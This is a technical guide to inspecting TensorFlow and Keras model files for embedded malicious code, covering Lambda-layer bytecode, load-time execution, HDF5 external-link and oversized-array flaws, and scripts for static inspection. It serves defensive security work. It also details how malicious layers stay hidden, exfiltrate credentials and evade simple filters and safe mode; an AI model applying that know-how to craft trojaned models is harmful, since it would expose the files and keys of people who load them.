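# Detecting malicious code in saved TensorFlow and Keras model files

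## How a saved model file can contain code

TensorFlow is an open-source library from Google for building and running neural networks. Keras is a Python library that serves as its default interface. A programmer lists the layers of a network, Keras assembles them, and TensorFlow does the arithmetic. Training a large network takes a lot of computing, so people save trained models to disk and share them. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models, hosts more than two million of them. Anyone who downloads a Keras model can usually restore it with one call to the `load_model` function and start making predictions.

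Most of the bytes in a saved TensorFlow or Keras model file are numbers, but the file also has to describe what to do with them, and that description can include instructions that go well beyond arithmetic. TensorFlow's developers explain in their security documentation, under the heading "TensorFlow models are programs", that a running model may read and write files, exchange data over the network and start other processes. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, quotes this documentation at length in *Machine Learning Models are Code* (2023).

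### Architecture and weights

A model's architecture is the description of its layers or operations and how they connect. Its weights are the numbers learned in training. For a simple layer that turns 10 input values into 64 output values, the architecture gives the type of layer (`Dense`), the number of outputs and a few settings in a few lines of text. The layer's weights are 640 multipliers and 64 offsets. In a large model, the weights may take up gigabytes while the architecture remains small enough to read.

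Inspection starts with the architecture because that is the part that can contain code. Keras normally loads the weights into memory as arrays and does not execute them. Weights can affect which steps of a computation run, and an attacker could store data among them for later use, but in either case something in the architecture has to act on the numbers. Bad behaviour trained into the weights, such as misreading a certain road sign, is a separate problem that inspecting the architecture will not reveal.

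### What is on disk in each format

A SavedModel, TensorFlow's own format, is a directory. Its main file, `saved_model.pb`, stores the model's computation as a graph, a network of operations such as matrix products in which the output of one feeds the next. The file uses Protocol Buffers (protobuf), a compact binary encoding that programs read using a schema. The weights are in a subdirectory called `variables`, and a subdirectory called `assets` may hold extra files such as word lists. If Keras 2 saved the model, the directory often contains a second protobuf file, `keras_metadata.pb`, with a record for each Keras layer. The directory then describes the architecture both as TensorFlow operations and as Keras layers, and the two descriptions can contain different kinds of code. The graph can contain operations that read and write files, but it cannot carry arbitrary Python because, as HiddenLayer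 found, TensorFlow's operation for calling Python from a graph works only inside the Python program that invokes it. The Keras records can contain compiled Python functions.

The older single-file Keras format is an HDF5 file with the extension `.h5`. HDF5 is a general container for scientific data. It stores arrays in groups, and both can have short labels called attributes. Keras puts the weights in the arrays and writes the architecture in an attribute named `model_config` as JSON, a plain-text format for nested lists and named values. Keras also uses `.h5` for files that hold only weights, so an inspector cannot tell from the extension alone whether a file includes an architecture.

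Keras can export a model's architecture by itself as a JSON file. This file can hold the same compiled functions as the other Keras formats, although it looks like harmless settings because it has no weights and opens in any text editor.

The current Keras format, `.keras`, is an ordinary ZIP archive. Its `config.json` holds the architecture, a separate HDF5 file holds the weights, and a metadata file records the Keras version. Digregorio and colleagues class it as a data-based format, one that describes a model rather than storing its code, but say it becomes a hybrid of data and executable code once it contains a compiled function.

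| Format | Where the architecture lies | What code it can hold |
|---|---|---|
| SavedModel directory | The graph in `saved_model.pb`; descriptions of Keras layers, where present, in `keras_metadata.pb` | In the graph, operations that act on files or the network; in the Keras records, compiled Python functions and references to existing functions |
| HDF5 file (`.h5`) | JSON text in the `model_config` attribute | Compiled Python functions and references to existing functions |
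| JSON file | The whole file | The same as HDF5 |
| `.keras` archive | `config.json` inside the ZIP file | The same as HDF5 |

### Why a Lambda layer stores a function

The file needs no code for most layers. Keras includes the code for a `Dense` layer, for example, so the file can just give the layer's name and settings. A programmer can define a new kind of layer by writing a Python class, but the file normally still holds only a name and settings, so whoever loads the model must already have the class.

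The exception is the Lambda layer, which wraps a Python function that the model's author supplies, typically a line or two of mathematics for which Keras has no built-in layer. The official reference page, Keras' *Lambda layer*, recommends it for simple operations and quick experiments. The function exists only in the author's program, so Keras has to put it in the file for the model to work on another machine. The same page warns that Keras saves the function as Python bytecode, the low-level instructions into which Python compiles it, and calls the result "fundamentally non-portable and potentially unsafe".

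The function passes through four forms on its way into the file. The example below traces them for a function that halves its input:

```python
import codecs, marshal

halve = lambda x: x / 2                         # Python source
code  = halve.__code__                          # code object
raw   = marshal.dumps(code)                     # marshal bytes
text  = codecs.encode(raw, "base64").decode()   # base64 text
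```

Python compiles the function's source as soon as it reads the definition, producing a code object that holds the bytecode and the constants and names it uses. Python's `marshal` module, which also produces the contents of compiled `.pyc` files, turns the code object into a string of bytes. JSON cannot store raw bytes, so Keras encodes them in base64, which represents any data with 64 letters, digits and symbols. The code therefore appears in the layer's entry as a block of meaningless-looking characters, along with default values for the function's arguments and any values the function captured from the code around it.

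Part of a Keras file published by HiddenLayer shows how much of a function a saved Lambda layer preserves. The layer's base64 text decodes to six bytecode instructions that pass the input and two captured values to a function named `_fixed_padding` and return the result. The captured values, 7 and 1, are stored next to the text in the file, and the code object names them `kernel_size` and `rate`. It also records the path of the source file, which is part of a library for detecting objects in images. The function pads the edges of a picture, an ordinary step in an image model. HiddenLayer presented the text as the contents of a test file called `exploit.h5`, but the disassembly printed below it is of different code, a function that prints the word "INFECTED". The mix-up is minor, and the padding function shows that legitimate models contain Lambda layers too.

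In this sample, the file contains the instructions to call `_fixed_padding` but not that function's code. When Keras 2 rebuilds a Lambda function, it looks for such names in its own module, in the module where the author defined the function (if that module is loaded) and among any objects the user supplies. A function that imports everything it needs from Python's standard library doesn't need these lookups, so it will work on almost any machine with a compatible version of Python.

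Keras 2 and Keras 3 differ in which Lambda layer functions they save as bytecode. The version 2 source code, from Keras (2024), checks whether a function has the type `LambdaType`. All functions written in Python have this type, so Keras 2 saves named functions as bytecode as well as anonymous ones, which are written with the keyword `lambda`. The Keras 3 source code, from Keras, also checks that the function's name is `<lambda>`, and records any other function by module and name. The documentation page for a related helper, TensorFlow's *tfp.layers.util.serialize_function*, says that Keras saves anonymous functions as bytecode and named functions by name, which matches Keras 3 but not Keras 2. An inspector has to check for both bytecode and named functions, since a Keras 3 file with no bytecode may still direct the loader to a function that exists on the user's machine. A Keras 2 Lambda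 layer also has three places for a function, all saved in the same way: the main one, one that computes the shape of the output and one that computes a mask (a marker of which inputs to ignore).

Keras saves Lambda functions with Python's marshal module, although some papers call this step pickling. Digregorio and colleagues, for instance, list pickle as the code-based part of Keras files in their comparison of formats. Pickle is Python's general-purpose module for saving objects, and PyTorch relies on it. Pickle data is a series of instructions for rebuilding objects, and those instructions can call functions, so reading the data with pickle can be enough to run an attacker's code. Reading marshal data produces a code object without running it. An inspector can therefore decode a Lambda function safely in that respect, but a scanner that looks only for pickle instructions will miss it. Malformed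 marshal data can still crash Python, and the format changes between Python versions, so a file written under one version may be unreadable under another.

### When the function runs

Code in a model file may run at load time, when a program restores the model, or at inference, when the model makes a prediction. If the code runs only at inference, a user can load a suspicious model and inspect it first, but code that runs at load time will already have run before the user can inspect the loaded model.

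Published descriptions of Lambda layers are not precise about when the code runs. Digregorio and colleagues write that the bytecode executes at load time. The proof of concept in Microsoft's *Abusing ML model file formats to create malware on AI systems* loads a model and makes a prediction in a single run. The message from its Lambda function appears twice, and the output doesn't show which step produced which line.

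In the Keras 2 source code, the Lambda layer's `from_config` method turns the stored text back into a function without running it, and the layer's `call` method runs it. Taken alone, this would suggest that a restored model wouldn't run the function until someone uses it to make a prediction.

Keras calls a functional model's layers when it loads the model. Most Keras models with any branching are functional, which means Keras represents them as a record of layers called on one another's outputs, and it has to repeat those calls to restore the connections. The version 2 code for functional models, from Keras (2024), creates every layer in the record and then goes through them in order, under a comment that reads "Call layer on its inputs, thus creating the node". There is no data at this point, so Keras runs each layer's function on a placeholder that has a shape and a number type but no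 values, to learn what comes out. If the function also prints a message or opens a file, Python does that during loading.

Tests have shown that loading a saved model can run code stored in it. In 2024 the security blog Embrace The Red, in its *Machine Learning Attack Series*, added a Lambda layer to a model that recognises husky photographs. The layer's function printed a greeting and fetched a picture from a remote server. The model was saved as a SavedModel, and loading it printed the greeting, downloaded the picture and left the machine's name in the server's log. Listing the model's layers afterwards showed the added layer, `lambda_17`, at the end, but its function had already run. HiddenLayer got the same result with an HDF5 file and a "sequential" model, whose layers form a single chain.

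Keras can run Lambda bytecode when it loads a SavedModel, even though the model's graph contains no Python. According to a comment in the Keras source code, the loader first tries to rebuild each object from its stored configuration and uses the saved graph only if that fails. A program that runs the graph without Keras, as many production servers do, does not run the Lambda bytecode.

The function usually runs again at the first prediction, when Keras ordinarily has TensorFlow "trace" the model. TensorFlow runs the model's Python code once, records the resulting operations as a graph and reuses that graph for later predictions. Printing and file access happen during the trace and do not recur unless something, such as an input of a new shape, forces another trace. One run at load time and one at the first prediction would account for Microsoft's two messages.

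Keras 3 keeps the same design. Its code for functional models also calls every layer while restoring the model, and JFrog's *Is TensorFlow Keras “Safe Mode” Actually Safe?* (2025) demonstrated a Lambda layer running a function at load time in that version. Keras 3 may not run every Lambda function at this stage. One purpose of the call is to work out the shape of the output, and if a layer declares that shape in advance, there is less reason to run the function before a prediction. It is safest to assume that a Lambda function may run as soon as the model loads, and not to take an uneventful load as evidence that the function is harmless.

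Harmful operations in a SavedModel graph mostly take effect at inference, when TensorFlow executes the graph. But a SavedModel can also specify initialisation steps that TensorFlow runs when it loads the model.

### The threat

Malicious code in a model file runs with the privileges of the user who loads it. An attacker can upload a malicious model to a public hub, or alter a model on a shared drive from which colleagues and production systems load it. The victim may load the model to try it out, train it further or convert it to another format. The attacker needs no access to the victim's computer, and can add a malicious layer to an existing model without further training.

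Code in the file runs inside the victim's own process and can do whatever that process can do. In security documentation quoted by HiddenLayer, TensorFlow's developers state that TensorFlow "itself is not a sandbox" (a closed-off environment that limits what a program can reach) and that a model acts with the permissions of the TensorFlow process. Those permissions may cover personal files and the keys to cloud accounts on a researcher's laptop, or confidential datasets on a training server. The attacker would need a further weakness to go beyond them, for example to take over the whole machine from a restricted account.

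The victim may not notice the malicious code running. In Microsoft's demonstration, the added layer returns its input unchanged, so the model's predictions stay correct and testing its accuracy would not expose the layer. The layer's function also collects the process's environment variables, the settings where services often keep passwords and access keys, and sends them out over an encrypted web connection of a kind that many networks allow.

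### How the problem came to light

Security researchers had long known that saved Python objects could carry code. In 2011, Marco Slaviero presented a guide to exploiting pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, at the Black Hat security conference. TensorFlow does not use pickle for its models, so its users had less reason to worry.

Microsoft published its proof of concept on the wiki of Counterfit, its open-source tool for testing the security of AI systems. The article is undated but cites work from 2023, and *On malicious models*, a blog post from 30 March 2023, already refers readers to Counterfit for information on opening and inspecting model files. Microsoft took the idea from `ctx`, a malicious Python package that stole environment variables, and showed that a Lambda layer could do the same. It also showed how to extract the bytecode from SavedModel, HDF5 and JSON files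 and disassemble it into readable instructions. Microsoft had not yet seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

HiddenLayer's article followed on 9 May 2023. It covered Lambda layers in HDF5 files and also the graph, for which the company built small test models that read and wrote files using only standard TensorFlow operations. HiddenLayer also found an earlier example, `exploit.h5`, which someone had uploaded on 25 December 2022 to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs. Its function only printed a word, and HiddenLayer believed it was a researcher's test of whether antivirus products would react.

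HiddenLayer reported its TensorFlow findings to Google, which decided they were not severe enough to track as a security bug and advised users to run untrusted models in a sandbox. This matched TensorFlow's stated position that models are programs. Keras added safe mode, a loading option meant to refuse embedded Lambda functions, but still allowed model files to contain them. OSV's security advisory *PYSEC-2026-3631* (2026) describes Keras 3.14.0 still rebuilding Lambda functions from marshal bytecode, in some cases without the safe-mode check.

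## Opening an untrusted file without running it

An inspector can read the architecture in any of these formats with ordinary file-reading tools. Inspectors should never call `load_model` to find out what a file contains, because loading may run the code they are looking for. Safe mode does not remove this danger. Digregorio and colleagues found that Keras ignored the setting without warning for HDF5 files, and they built a `.keras` file that switched safe mode off while Keras was loading it.

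### The copy and the workspace

The first step is to record a SHA-256 hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the file changes. The hash ties the findings to one exact file. The inspector can also search malware databases for it without disclosing the model, which uploading the file would do. A SavedModel is a directory, so it needs one hash per file:

```
sha256sum suspect.h5
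find suspect_model -type f -exec sha256sum {} +
```

The inspector keeps the original read-only and works on a copy, preferably in a virtual machine created for the job and deleted afterwards. A container is quicker to set up but shares the host's operating-system kernel, so it provides weaker isolation. The workspace should have no network connection, no saved passwords or cloud keys, and no folders shared with the host except a read-only one for the file. An ordinary user account with limits on memory and running time is enough.

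These precautions matter even though the inspector doesn't intend to run anything. Programs that read HDF5, ZIP and protobuf files use lengths and positions that the file's author chose. Much of this software, including the HDF5 library, is written in C, where mishandling a bad length can corrupt memory and sometimes let an attacker take control. Decoding marshal data carries a similar risk. If an attacker does take control, an isolated workspace leaves them little to steal and no way to send it out.

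Python's standard library can read ZIP and JSON files, and the h5py package can read HDF5 files. The inspector should install the necessary tools before disconnecting the machine from the network, and can leave out Keras and the TensorFlow runtime so that the machine cannot load the model by accident.

### Identifying the format

The sender chooses a file's name and extension, so the inspector should identify the format from the contents. HDF5 and ZIP files have signatures, fixed sequences of bytes that mark the format.

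| Format | What to look for |
|---|---|
| HDF5 file | `89 48 44 46 0d 0a 1a 0a` at byte 0, 512, 1024, 2048 and so on, doubling each time |
| `.keras` archive | The ZIP signature `50 4b 03 04`, normally at byte 0, and a `config.json` among the contents |
| SavedModel | A directory containing `saved_model.pb`, or its text version `saved_model.pbtxt` |
| JSON file | Text that begins with `{` after any spaces and parses as JSON |

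The second, third and fourth bytes of the HDF5 signature are the letters "HDF", but the signature need not come at the start of the file. According to HDF Group's *HDF5 File Format Specification Version 4.0*, the format allows other content before the signature so that people can wrap an HDF5 file in another format or add a description. Checking only the first eight bytes for the signature would miss such a file.

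ZIP files allow something similar, because ZIP readers find the table of contents from the end of the file. One file can therefore be valid in both formats. The function below tests for each and reports every match:

```python
import os, zipfile

HDF5 = bytes.fromhex("894844460d0a1a0a")

def identify(path):
    found, offset = [], 0
    size = os.path.getsize(path)
    with open(path, "rb") as f:
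        while offset + 8 <= size:
            f.seek(offset)
            if f.read(8) == HDF5:
                found.append(f"HDF5 at byte {offset}")
                break
            offset = offset * 2 or 512
    if zipfile.is_zipfile(path):
        found.append("ZIP")
    return found
```

If a file matches both the ZIP and HDF5 formats, the inspector should examine it as each and treat it as suspicious, since Keras has no reason to produce such a file. A ZIP signature doesn't establish that a file is a Keras model, because PyTorch models and many office documents are also ZIP files. Protobuf has no signature, so a SavedModel is recognisable only by its file names and by whether the main file parses under the right schema. The inspector should also record the file's extension, because Keras 3 uses it to choose a loading method, and report any mismatch between the extension and the contents,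 though it may be an innocent mistake.

### Listing every file in the package

A model package can contain files that the model's author never mentions, so the inspector should list everything before opening any of it. The list for a SavedModel directory should include symbolic links (entries that point to another location), which the `find` command above skips. A link that points outside the directory could cause an inspection tool to read another file on the machine.

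Python's `zipfile` module can list the names and sizes of the files in a `.keras` archive without unpacking them. The archive normally contains `config.json`, `metadata.json`, a weights file called `model.weights.h5` and sometimes a folder of assets. The inspector should report absolute paths and names containing `..`, which can make an unpacking program write outside its target folder. It should also report duplicate names, because if an archive has two entries called `config.json`, one tool may read the first and another the second. The release notes in NewReleases' *pypi keras 3.14.1* list a fix for a bug in how Keras checked the paths of files it unpacked from archives, including `.keras` files. An inspector can avoid this problem by reading each entry from the archive and, if the entry has to be written to disk, choosing a new file name for it.

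The list should also cover any SavedModel inside the package or beside it. The Keras layer `TFSMLayer` runs a SavedModel stored at a path given in the architecture, so a `.keras` file whose own layers look harmless can load a second model with its own graph. GitLab's *CVE-2026-1462* (2026), an entry in the software company's security advisory database, describes Keras 3.13.0 loading an attacker's SavedModel this way even in safe mode. The release notes in NewReleases' *pypi keras 3.12.1* record that Keras began blocking the layer in safe mode. Any `saved_model.pb` in the package needs separate inspection, and a path to a SavedModel that is missing from the package should be reported as a finding.

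### Weights that come from other files

The public vulnerability catalogue CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) lists five flaws for 2026 that involve the HDF5 weights in Keras models. None of them requires a Lambda layer or any code in the architecture. They matter to inspectors because a carelessly written inspection tool can have the same flaws as Keras.

Three HDF5 features let scientists spread a large dataset over several files. With external storage, an array's header names another file, of any type, and the HDF5 library reads the array's values from that file's raw bytes. An external link points to an object in a different HDF5 file. A virtual dataset assembles one array from pieces of others, which may be in different HDF5 files. In each case, the library fetches the data automatically when a program reads the array. In an untrusted model, these features let the author choose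 which files on the user's machine Keras will read.

CVE-2026-1669 covers external storage and external links. As OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2546* (2026) explains, Keras followed both when it loaded weights, so it copied the contents of a local file into the model as if they were learned numbers. Safe mode gave no protection because it checks the objects that Keras rebuilds from the architecture, not the weights. The attacker still has to get the data back, which is possible if the user re-saves and shares the model or lets other people query it. For example, an all-zero input to a `Dense` layer cancels the multipliers, so the layer outputs its offsets if it applies no further function. If those offsets came from a private key, the output reproduces the key's bytes as numbers.

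The advisory's October 2025 test logged the system calls Keras made while loading a set of weights. Keras opened `/etc/hosts`, and the file's text appeared in the model. OSV lists the same result for an external link to `/etc/passwd`, but this is harder to accept because an external link must point to an HDF5 file and `/etc/passwd` is plain text. External storage is a more serious problem than external links because it works on any file the user can read.

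The first fix overlooked virtual datasets, and this became CVE-2026-12480. The security company Rapid7 traces it to two places in the Keras code that did not check whether a dataset was virtual. A later entry, OSV's *CVE-2026-9335* (2026), says that Keras had helper functions that rejected links, but `load_weights` and the `KerasFileEditor` utility did not use them.

### Arrays that declare enormous shapes

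An HDF5 file states an array's shape separately from its values, and it need not store parts of the array that nobody has written. A small file can therefore declare an array far larger than any computer's memory. In CVE-2026-0897, `KerasFileEditor` believed the declared shape and tried to reserve memory for the whole array. GitLab's *CVE-2026-0897* (2026) gives the example of a table with 50,000,000 rows and 50,000,000 columns. At four bytes per number, the size comes to:

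```
50,000,000 × 50,000,000   = 2.5 × 10^15 numbers
2.5 × 10^15 × 4 bytes     = 10^16 bytes
10^16 ÷ 2^50              ≈ 8.88 PiB
```

A pebibyte (PiB) is 2^50 bytes, or a little over a million gigabytes. The file that declares this array is only 100 to 400 kilobytes, so the array is at least 25 billion times the size of the file. The resulting crash doesn't steal anything, but it can stop a service that accepts models from the public. It can also stop an inspection, because a cautious user might well have chosen `KerasFileEditor`, Keras's tool for examining and editing weights files, to look inside a suspicious one.

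The fix for `KerasFileEditor` left the same weakness, CVE-2026-12570, in `load_model`. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-12570 keras* (2026) reports that the process ends with exit code 137, which here means the operating system killed it for running out of memory.

### Affected and fixed versions

| Flaw | Route | Affected Keras versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-1669 | External storage and external links | 3.0.0 to 3.12.0, 3.13.0 and 3.13.1 | 3.12.1, 3.13.2 |
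| CVE-2026-12480 | Virtual datasets | Up to 3.13.2; probably 3.14.0 | 3.12.2, 3.14.1 |
| CVE-2026-9335 | External links, through `load_weights` and `KerasFileEditor` | Up to 3.14.0 | 3.12.3, 3.15.0 |
| CVE-2026-0897 | Oversized shapes, through `KerasFileEditor` | 3.0.0 to 3.12.0, 3.13.0 and 3.13.1 | 3.12.1, 3.13.2 |
| CVE-2026-12570 | Oversized shapes, through `load_model` | Up to 3.14.0; 3.15.0 disputed | 3.12.3; 3.15.0 disputed |

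Keras maintains an older 3.12 series alongside its newer releases, so version 3.12.3 has fixes that 3.14.0 lacks. Rapid7 does not mention 3.14.0 when discussing virtual datasets, but Keras introduced its ban on them in 3.14.1, so it is prudent to treat 3.14.0 as affected. Version 3.14.1 also extended the checks to older `.h5` model files. The affected range for CVE-2026-1669 starts at 3.0.0, but Keras 2 may also be affected, because the first successful test was on TensorFlow 2.12.0, which came with Keras 2.

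The description in OSV's *CVE-2026-12570* (2026) lists version 3.15.0 as vulnerable, but the same entry's version data lists it as fixed. Red Hat's entry repeats the description, so it does not settle which is correct.

In the second half of 2026, pepy.tech's *keras*, a download counter page, listed 3.15.1 as the highest version number and 3.12.4, from 29 July, as the latest release. Many users were well behind. Version 3.10.0, which both CVE-2026-1669 and CVE-2026-0897 affect, accounted for 26% of downloads over three months, more than any other version, although that count includes automated build systems. Anyone who has to load models should check the advisories each time, since new ones keep appearing. For instance, OSV's *GHSA-v2w2-w228-c444* (2026) reports that a Keras layer for wrapping PyTorch models could read unsafe pickle data in 3.15.0.

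### Reading HDF5 without touching the arrays

Keras patched these flaws one loading route at a time, and some routes stayed open after the first fix. Checking the file itself avoids relying on which routes a given version of Keras protects. The h5py library can report an HDF5 array's shape, number type and any references to external files without reading its values, because these details are in the array's header. The model's architecture is stored in an attribute, so an inspector can find it without reading the arrays.

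The script below lists every link and array in an HDF5 file. For a `.keras` archive, the inspector extracts a copy of the weights file from the ZIP and runs the script on that copy.

```python
import h5py, math

def report(name, link):
    if not isinstance(link, h5py.HardLink):
        target = getattr(link, "filename", "same file")
        print("LINK", name, "->", target, link.path)
        return
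    item = f[name]
    if not isinstance(item, h5py.Dataset):
        return
    if item.external or item.is_virtual:
        print("EXTERNAL OR VIRTUAL", name, item.external)
        return
    declared = math.prod(item.shape or ()) * item.dtype.itemsize
    print(name, item.shape, declared, item.id.get_storage_size())

with h5py.File("copy.h5", "r") as f:
    f.visititems_links(report)
```

The script follows only hard links, the ordinary kind, which connect a name to an object in the same file. The more familiar h5py method `visititems` skips soft links (which refer to an object by its path) and external links, so a tool built on it could miss links the inspector needs to see. The script checks whether a dataset is virtual before reading its shape, because HDF5 sometimes has to open the source files to work out the shape. Python's integers have no upper limit, so multiplying the dimensions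 with `math.prod` cannot overflow and turn an enormous size into a small one.

Any external link, external storage or virtual dataset in a Keras model is grounds for rejecting the file or asking its author for an explanation. Keras saves ordinary weights directly in the file, so it doesn't need these features. The HDF Group specification also allows one logical HDF5 file to be split into several physical files, with the names of the others recorded near the start, but this would be equally out of place in a model.

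The last two numbers on each line of the script's output are the array's declared size and the space its values occupy in the file. Keras does not normally compress weights, so the two should be close. The inspector should investigate a large gap even if the declared size would fit in memory. The inspector should also set a size limit well below the workspace's memory and apply it to each array and to the total, since many moderate arrays can together cause the same crash.

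Compressed ZIP entries need a similar limit, because a small entry can expand to many gigabytes. The archive records the unpacked size of each entry, but the sender may have falsified it, so a safe tool unpacks in small pieces, counts the bytes and stops at the limit. JSON and protobuf files also need a size limit, which should be checked before parsing. Each parser should run in a separate process so that the inspector can record a crash and continue with the remaining files. A file that crashes the parser or fails to parse may still be malicious, so the inspector should record it as unexamined.

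## Finding embedded functions in HDF5, JSON and .keras architectures

HDF5 models, JSON exports and `.keras` archives all store the architecture as JSON, so an inspector can extract it with a few lines of Python and search it the same way in every format. JFrog, a software security company, publishes procedures for two of the formats in *TensorFlow H5 model with Lambda Layers containing malicious code* and *Keras model with Lambda Layers containing malicious code*. In both, the inspector finds the Lambda layers, decodes each layer's base64 text, decompiles it and reads the result. This catches the most common case, but Keras can also embed functions elsewhere in the architecture.

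### Extracting the JSON

These functions return the parsed JSON from each format:

```python
import h5py, json, zipfile

LIMIT = 50_000_000                      # largest JSON to accept, in bytes

def parse(stream):
    data = stream.read(LIMIT + 1)
    if len(data) > LIMIT:
        raise ValueError("JSON exceeds the limit")
    return json.loads(data)

def from_hdf5(path):
    wanted = ("model_config", "training_config")
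    with h5py.File(path, "r") as f:
        return {n: json.loads(f.attrs[n]) for n in wanted if n in f.attrs}

def from_json(path):
    with open(path, "rb") as f:
        return {"architecture": parse(f)}

def from_keras(path):
    result = {}
    with zipfile.ZipFile(path) as z:
        for n in ("config.json", "metadata.json"):
            if n in z.namelist():
                with z.open(n) as f:
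                    result[n] = parse(f)
    return result
```

In an HDF5 file, `model_config` is an attribute of the root group, the top level of the file. The h5py package may return it as text or bytes, and `json.loads` accepts both. A file without this attribute normally holds only weights, and the loading code in Keras' *hdf5_format.py* raises an error when given one. The architecture must then come from somewhere else, perhaps a JSON file or a Python script, which the inspector also needs to examine.

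An exported JSON file needs no extraction, but some scripts encode the JSON twice by mistake. Such a file begins with a quotation mark instead of a brace. Parsing it gives a string, which must be parsed again to get the architecture.

The `config.json` file in a `.keras` archive is usually small. In *Hunting Vulnerabilities in Keras Model Deserialization*, an article from huntr, which pays researchers for finding flaws in AI software, the file for a two-layer model is less than three kilobytes. The script also reads `metadata.json`, which contains the Keras version and save date. Keras doesn't need that file to load the model, so an archive without it may still load.

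The script uses Python's own `json` module because Keras's helper functions can do more than parse. The decoder for HDF5 models, in Keras's *json_utils.py*, turns some entries into TensorFlow objects as it reads them. Calling a layer's `from_config` method directly is riskier because, according to OSV, Keras 3.14.0 skipped its safe-mode check by doing this.

If a JSON object contains the same key twice, Python's `json` module keeps the last value without warning. Keras uses the same module, so the script reads the same value as Keras, but a text editor shows both values and another parser may keep the first. Duplicate keys serve no purpose in a Keras model file, so an inspector should report any.

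### The older encoding

The fragment below shows a Lambda layer as Keras 2 writes it. Its function, `lambda x, k=2: x / k`, halves the input. A real file would not contain the explanatory comments, and dots replace most of the code text.

```
{
  "class_name": "Lambda",
  "config": {
    "name": "halve",
    "function": ["4wIAAAAA...", [2], null],  // code, defaults, closure
    "function_type": "lambda",               // the bytecode is in this file
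    "module": "__main__",                    // where the author defined it
    "output_shape": null,
    "output_shape_type": "raw",              // a plain value, not a function
    "output_shape_module": null,
    "arguments": {}                          // extra values for each call
  }
}
```

The `function` entry is a list of three items, always in the same order:

| Item | What it can hold |
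|---|---|
| Code | The code object as marshal bytes in base64: bytecode, constants, names, and the code of any functions defined inside this one |
| Defaults | Values for arguments that the caller leaves out, or null |
| Closure | Values that the function captured from the code around it, or null |

An inspector should keep all three, because the code alone may not show what the function does. In this example, the bytecode divides `x` by `k`, but the number 2 appears only in the defaults. If a function opened a file or contacted a server, the path or address could be in the defaults or the closure, and the bytecode would show only a call with an unknown argument. The inspector should also keep the `arguments` dictionary, because the layer passes its contents to the function on every call.

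Closure values have to be representable in JSON. If the embedded function captured another function, the older HDF5 writer saves only the captured function's name, so someone inspecting the file may find an unexplained name in the closure.

Each of the layer's three function fields (`function`, `output_shape` and `mask`) has a companion field whose name ends in `_type`. Its value is `lambda` for embedded bytecode, `function` for a reference to a function by name, or `raw` for an ordinary value such as a list of dimensions. Named functions need different checks because their code is not in the file.

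### The newer encoding

Keras 3 replaces the list in a Lambda layer with a dictionary marked `__lambda__`, which labels the same three items:

```
"function": {
  "class_name": "__lambda__",
  "config": {"code": "4wIAAAAA...", "defaults": [2], "closure": null}
}
```

The sample file in huntr's article has only the `code` entry. It is probably abridged, because the Keras 3.10.0 loading code shown there looks up all three entries by name.

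For functions outside Lambda layers, the general saving code from Keras uses the same marker but puts the three items in a list under a single key, `value`:

```
"split": {
  "class_name": "__lambda__",
  "config": {"value": ["4wEAAAAA...", null, null]}
}
```

The file extension does not show which encoding to expect. huntr writes that the `.keras` format arrived with Keras 3.0, but Digregorio and colleagues date it to version 2.11, and the Keras 2 source code supports the earlier date. In Keras 2, *lambda_layer.py* checks for safe mode, an option that applies only to `.keras` archives, but still writes the older list. Keras' *serialization_lib.py* also used the `__lambda__` dictionary with a `value` key before Keras 3. A single archive from a late version of Keras 2 can therefore contain both encodings.

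The format of the code text also varies. Python's base64 encoder inserts a line break after every 76 characters, which appears as `\n` in JSON, so a search for one unbroken block of base64 finds only pieces. Models saved with Keras versions before 2.1.2 store the marshal bytes directly as text characters instead of using base64. The loading function in Keras (2021) tries base64 first, then falls back on the older form. It doesn't check which version saved the model, so an inspector should allow for either form in any file.

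### What a search for Lambda layers misses

To extract bytecode from HDF5 and JSON files, Microsoft published a short filter. With the file handling removed, it amounts to this:

```python
codes = [layer["config"]["function"][0]
         for layer in architecture["config"]["layers"]
         if layer["class_name"] == "Lambda"]
```

The filter works on Microsoft's test model, which has a single Lambda layer at the top level. However, it checks only the outermost list of layers, and Keras lets a programmer use a whole model as one layer of another. The outer list then has an entry such as `Sequential` or `Functional`, which contains a second list with the inner model's layers. The inner model can contain further models.

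Wrapper layers can hide a Lambda layer in a similar way. `TimeDistributed` applies a layer separately to each step of a sequence, and `Bidirectional` runs a layer over a sequence in both directions. Both store the wrapped layer in their own settings, so the filter reads only the wrapper's class name. Such nesting is common enough that Keras has special code for loading the weights of layers inside these two wrappers and inside nested models.

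Some embedded functions are not inside a Lambda layer. In *Cloning of TextVectorization Layer with Split Function Not Working*, a question on TensorFlow's discussion forum, a user passes a `lambda` function as the `split` setting of a `TextVectorization` layer, which turns text into numbers, to split text at vertical bars. When Keras 3 saves a layer, it converts any anonymous function in the layer's settings into a `__lambda__` dictionary. A Keras test does this with a squaring function stored under the name `activation`.

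The filter can also go wrong on the layers it does find. It keeps the code, which is the first item of the list, but discards the defaults and the closure. It ignores the `output_shape` and `mask` fields. It stops with an error on a file with the newer encoding, because `function` is then a dictionary with no item 0. If the layer refers to its function by name, the filter returns only the first letter of the name.

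### A recursive walk

A more reliable search visits every dictionary and list in the JSON and recognises functions by their form, whatever layer or setting contains them. In pseudocode:

```
walk(value, path, marked):
    if marked or looks_like_function(value):
        add (path, value) to findings

    if value is a dictionary:
        for each key and child in value:
            m = (value has key + "_type", and it equals "lambda")
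            walk(child, path + "." + key, m)

    if value is a list:
        for each position and child in value:
            walk(child, path + "[" + position + "]", false)

looks_like_function(value):
    true if value is a dictionary whose class_name is "__lambda__"
    true if value is a list of three items, where the first is text
         and each of the others is null, a list or a dictionary
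    otherwise false

walk(architecture, "", false)
for each finding at some path P:
    merge any finding at P.config.value or P.items into it
```

The `marked` argument handles the Keras 2 fields that have a companion `_type` field. When `function_type` is `lambda`, for example, the walk reports the `function` entry even if it isn't a list of three items, because the Keras 2 loader also accepts the code text on its own.

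The final merging step prevents double counting, because a `__lambda__` dictionary with a `value` key matches once as a dictionary and again as the list inside it. The path ending in `.items` covers lists that Keras has wrapped in a dictionary marked `__tuple__`. The HDF5 writer produces plain lists, but the HDF5 loader also accepts wrapped ones. Keras uses wrapped lists in the layer records of a SavedModel, and the same walk works on those records once they are extracted from `keras_metadata.pb`.

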